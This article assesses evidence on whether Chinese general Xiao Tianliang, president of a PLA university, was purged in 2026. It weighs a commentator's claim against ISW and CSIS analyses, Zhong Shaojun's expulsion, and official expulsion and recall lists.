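Xiao's last firmly dated public appearance was the ceremony on 28 March 2024 at which he became a full general. He presumably attended many later events as university president, but the Chinese press rarely covers speeches and graduations at a military academy. In January 2026 a commentator outside the official media reported that Xi had purged him. No Chinese authority appears to have confirmed this or named a new president of the university.

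### Whether the university has a new president

On 16 July 2026, PLA Daily described how the university teaches discipline and honesty to senior officers. The officers hear a lecture on the subject the day they arrive and find cards with the rules in their rooms, and patrols check the campus for violations. The article quoted a leader of the university but didn't name its president or political commissar. The omission proves little, since the article doesn't name the student it quotes either.

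In June 2026, China Youth Daily reported that Lei Yongjun had replaced Li Xiang as president of the National University of Defense Technology, the science and engineering school. The headline is easy to misread as being about Xiao's university. The change became known because the school's website described Lei's visits to two high schools in Hunan to recruit students. A change at Xiao's university could become known just as quietly.

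The lack of a named successor is also weak evidence that Xiao is still in office. After Xi opened a training course for senior officers in April 2026, Tang predicted in *Xi Signals Reassessment of Senior Generals* that most key posts would stay with acting holders for at least several months, because Xi did not trust the surviving commanders enough to promote them. An acting president could therefore be running the university without any announcement. This argument has weakened somewhat since July, when Xi appointed a new air force commander and a new head of military discipline.

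The encyclopedia article *Xiao Tianliang* still listed him as president in March 2026, but its editors would probably not change the entry until someone published a successor's name. Even a successor's appointment would not prove a purge, because Xiao turned 64 in November 2026 and officers of his grade normally retire at 65.

### David Tsai's claim

The claim comes from David Tsai, a commentator who posts on X. He wrote in January 2026 that Xi had purged both Xiao and Zhong Shaojun, the university's former political commissar. Most readers of English will have seen the claim in *Xi Jinping's Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated* (2026), which the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation, published on 30 January. The institute noted that the Party had not reported any action against either man.

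The institute took Tsai seriously because he had broken the news of investigations into Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. The defence ministry announced the investigations later, on 24 January. In August the two men also lost their seats on the state Central Military Commission, which left it with two active members, including Xi, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026).

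The Institute for the Study of War also credits Tsai with a wider record of accurate early reports, but the only support it cites is another post from his own account. It does not explain how he learned about Xiao or specify what had happened to Xiao, and "purged" can mean anything from detention for questioning to dismissal or expulsion from the Party. The institute added useful context but no second source, so an article that cites it for Xiao's removal still relies on Tsai.

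### Zhong Shaojun's case

Zhong was a more prominent target than Xiao. He had been Xi's office secretary for decades and ran the Central Military Commission's General Office from 2018 to 2024. He then served as the university's commissar until October 2025, when he was replaced for unknown reasons.

Official confirmation took most of another year. A congress notice of 28 August 2026 announced that Zhong had lost his seat in the National People's Congress, China's legislature. The General Office's unit, not the university's, had recalled him, so a search limited to the university would have missed the decision. In October the Central Committee, the Party body of several hundred senior officials, approved a report on his "serious violations of discipline and law" and confirmed the Politburo's earlier decision to expel him.

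Tsai was thus right about Zhong, roughly seven months before the first official sign of punishment. This makes his claim about Xiao more credible, though perhaps by less than it seems. Zhong had lost his post three months before Tsai wrote, so an informed observer could have guessed the same without a source. Nothing comparable was publicly known about Xiao. The confirmation about Zhong is good evidence for the claim about Xiao if one well-placed person told Tsai about both men, but hardly any if Tsai or his source inferred Xiao's fall from Zhong's.

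The fact that both men worked at the university does not help much either, because the plenum's communiqué does not say what Zhong did or where, and he spent most of his career elsewhere.

### How CSIS counts missing officers

The broadest evidence is a CSIS (2026) database of Chinese military purges, which covers generals and lieutenant generals up to 20 February 2026. In the accompanying analysis, *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) count 36 officers officially purged since 2022 and another 65 who are missing or potentially purged.

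The researchers base the second number on officers' absences from important meetings they should have attended. At the Central Committee's plenum in October 2025, for example, 14 generals and five lieutenant generals were absent, not counting those the Party had already expelled. Illness or travel might explain one absence, but so many at one meeting are hard to explain innocently.

The method has a mixed record in individual cases, though its successes are impressive. In February 2026, Lin and colleagues counted the leaders of nearly all five theaters as purged or potentially purged, when the Party had formally expelled only one theater commander, Lin Xiangyang. By October it had also expelled Wang Haijiang, the former Western Theater commander. But Wang Qiang, the former Central Theater commander, went missing, then reappeared before he was replaced. Defence minister Dong Jun also seems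 to have survived an investigation.

Lin and colleagues do not name Xiao, but their figures suggest that he came under investigation. He was one of 35 officers whom Xi promoted to full general from 2020 onwards. Only three of the 35 seem to have escaped investigation: one who died of ill health and two whom Xi promoted in December 2025. Xiao was promoted in 2024 and nothing suggests that he has died, so he should be among the other 32.

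CSIS counts 29 of those 32 as purged or potentially purged, which leaves three. Dong is evidently one of them and Wang Qiang is probably another. Xiao could be the third, but CSIS more likely counts him among the 29. It also leaves him off its short list of full generals whom Xi could immediately choose for the high command. His entry in the CSIS database is a more reliable guide to how CSIS classes him than this arithmetic.

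A later press count agrees with CSIS. In July 2026 the Hong Kong newspaper Sing Tao reported that two promotions had raised the number of full generals from four to six. CSIS had named only four still serving in February: Zhang Shengmin, Dong Jun, Yang Zhibin and Han Shengyan. Sing Tao does not name its four, but they are presumably the same men, without Xiao. The newspaper may have taken the figure from CSIS or a similar tally, so its count is not necessarily independent.

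In CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* (2026), Taylor Fravel counts 25 posts at the grade of theater commander and writes that, by the database's measure, there has been a purge at every one. The university's presidency carries that grade, but he does not list the posts, so it is unclear whether he includes it.

CSIS therefore probably regards Xiao as having at least been investigated. It is much less clear what evidence its researchers used in his case. If he had no seat on the Central Committee, he had no reason to attend the October 2025 plenum, and his absence would not be evidence of anything. The researchers may have noticed that he missed some other event, or they may have counted him because of Tsai's claim, which was a month old when they finished collecting data. If they relied on Tsai, the CSIS count does not independently support his claim.

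### The expulsion and recall lists

The October 2026 communiqué names 16 military men among those whose cases the Central Committee reviewed, including Zhong but not Xiao. Xiao's absence does not rule out his expulsion, because the list covers only the committee's own members and alternates (reserve members who move up when seats fall vacant). All 33 expulsions that Caixin counted at the plenum were of members (24) or alternates (nine). The Party publishes these cases because punishing a member or alternate requires a review by the full committee. It can expel an officer who has no seat without waiting for a plenum or telling the public.

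The congress notices are similarly limited because they cover only deputies to the legislature. Xiao's name does not appear in the notice of 26 June 2026, the August notice that named Zhong or the notice of 6 November 2026. Caixin counted 46 military deputies recalled between 2023 and November 2026. That November, four major generals became the first military deputies since 2023 to resign their seats.

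Xiao probably had no seat on the Party's Central Committee or in the legislature. The CV that UPNM posted in July 2023 lists neither, though the Party had chosen the current Central Committee the previous October and the current legislature had first met in March. An official biography would normally include a Central Committee seat because it is a high honor. Xiao was also still a vice president when the Party chose the committee, which made him a less obvious candidate. But the CV is only a paragraph written for foreigners, so the omission does not prove that he had no seat.

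Absence from the October expulsion list does not prove that an officer is safe, even if he had a seat on the committee. The June and August notices ended the terms of ten military deputies after their units recalled them, but only three, Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli and Zhong, appear on the list. The other seven may not have had seats on the committee, or their cases may be unfinished.

Several of the recalled or expelled officers had close connections with Xiao's career:

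| Officer | Connection with Xiao | Official action |
|---|---|---|
| He Weidong | Presided at his promotion to general | Expulsion from the Party, October 2025 |
| Zhang Youxia | Read out the promotion order | Recall, August 2026; expulsion confirmed, October 2026 |
| Wang Renhua | Became a general at the same ceremony | Expulsion confirmed, October 2026 |
| Xu Xueqiang | Preceded him as president | Recall, June 2026 |
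| Zhong Shaojun | Political commissar of his university | Recall, August 2026; expulsion confirmed, October 2026 |

CSIS found that 41 of the 47 officers who were full generals in 2022, or rose to posts at that level afterwards, were purged or potentially purged. A similar table for almost any Chinese general would therefore contain many of the same names, so this one is weaker evidence against Xiao than it looks, though his survival would still be unusual.

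### No established wrongdoing

No Chinese authority is known to have accused Xiao of an offence, and neither the Institute for the Study of War nor Lin and colleagues attribute one to him. If he is under investigation, he might still emerge from it, as Dong Jun seems to have done. Lin and colleagues say such investigations often take months and sometimes up to a year.

An official charge, if one came, might not explain much. The authorities usually cite corruption, but Lin and colleagues report that observers also suspect poor performance, doubts about loyalty, and Xi's wish to break up officers' patronage networks. Thomas Christensen, writing in the CSIS collection, calls the corruption charge against Zhang Youxia a red herring, arguing that the whole PLA has long been corrupt and that anyone near the top has at least tolerated bribery. It would be unfair to apply this sweeping judgement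 to Xiao without evidence about his own conduct.
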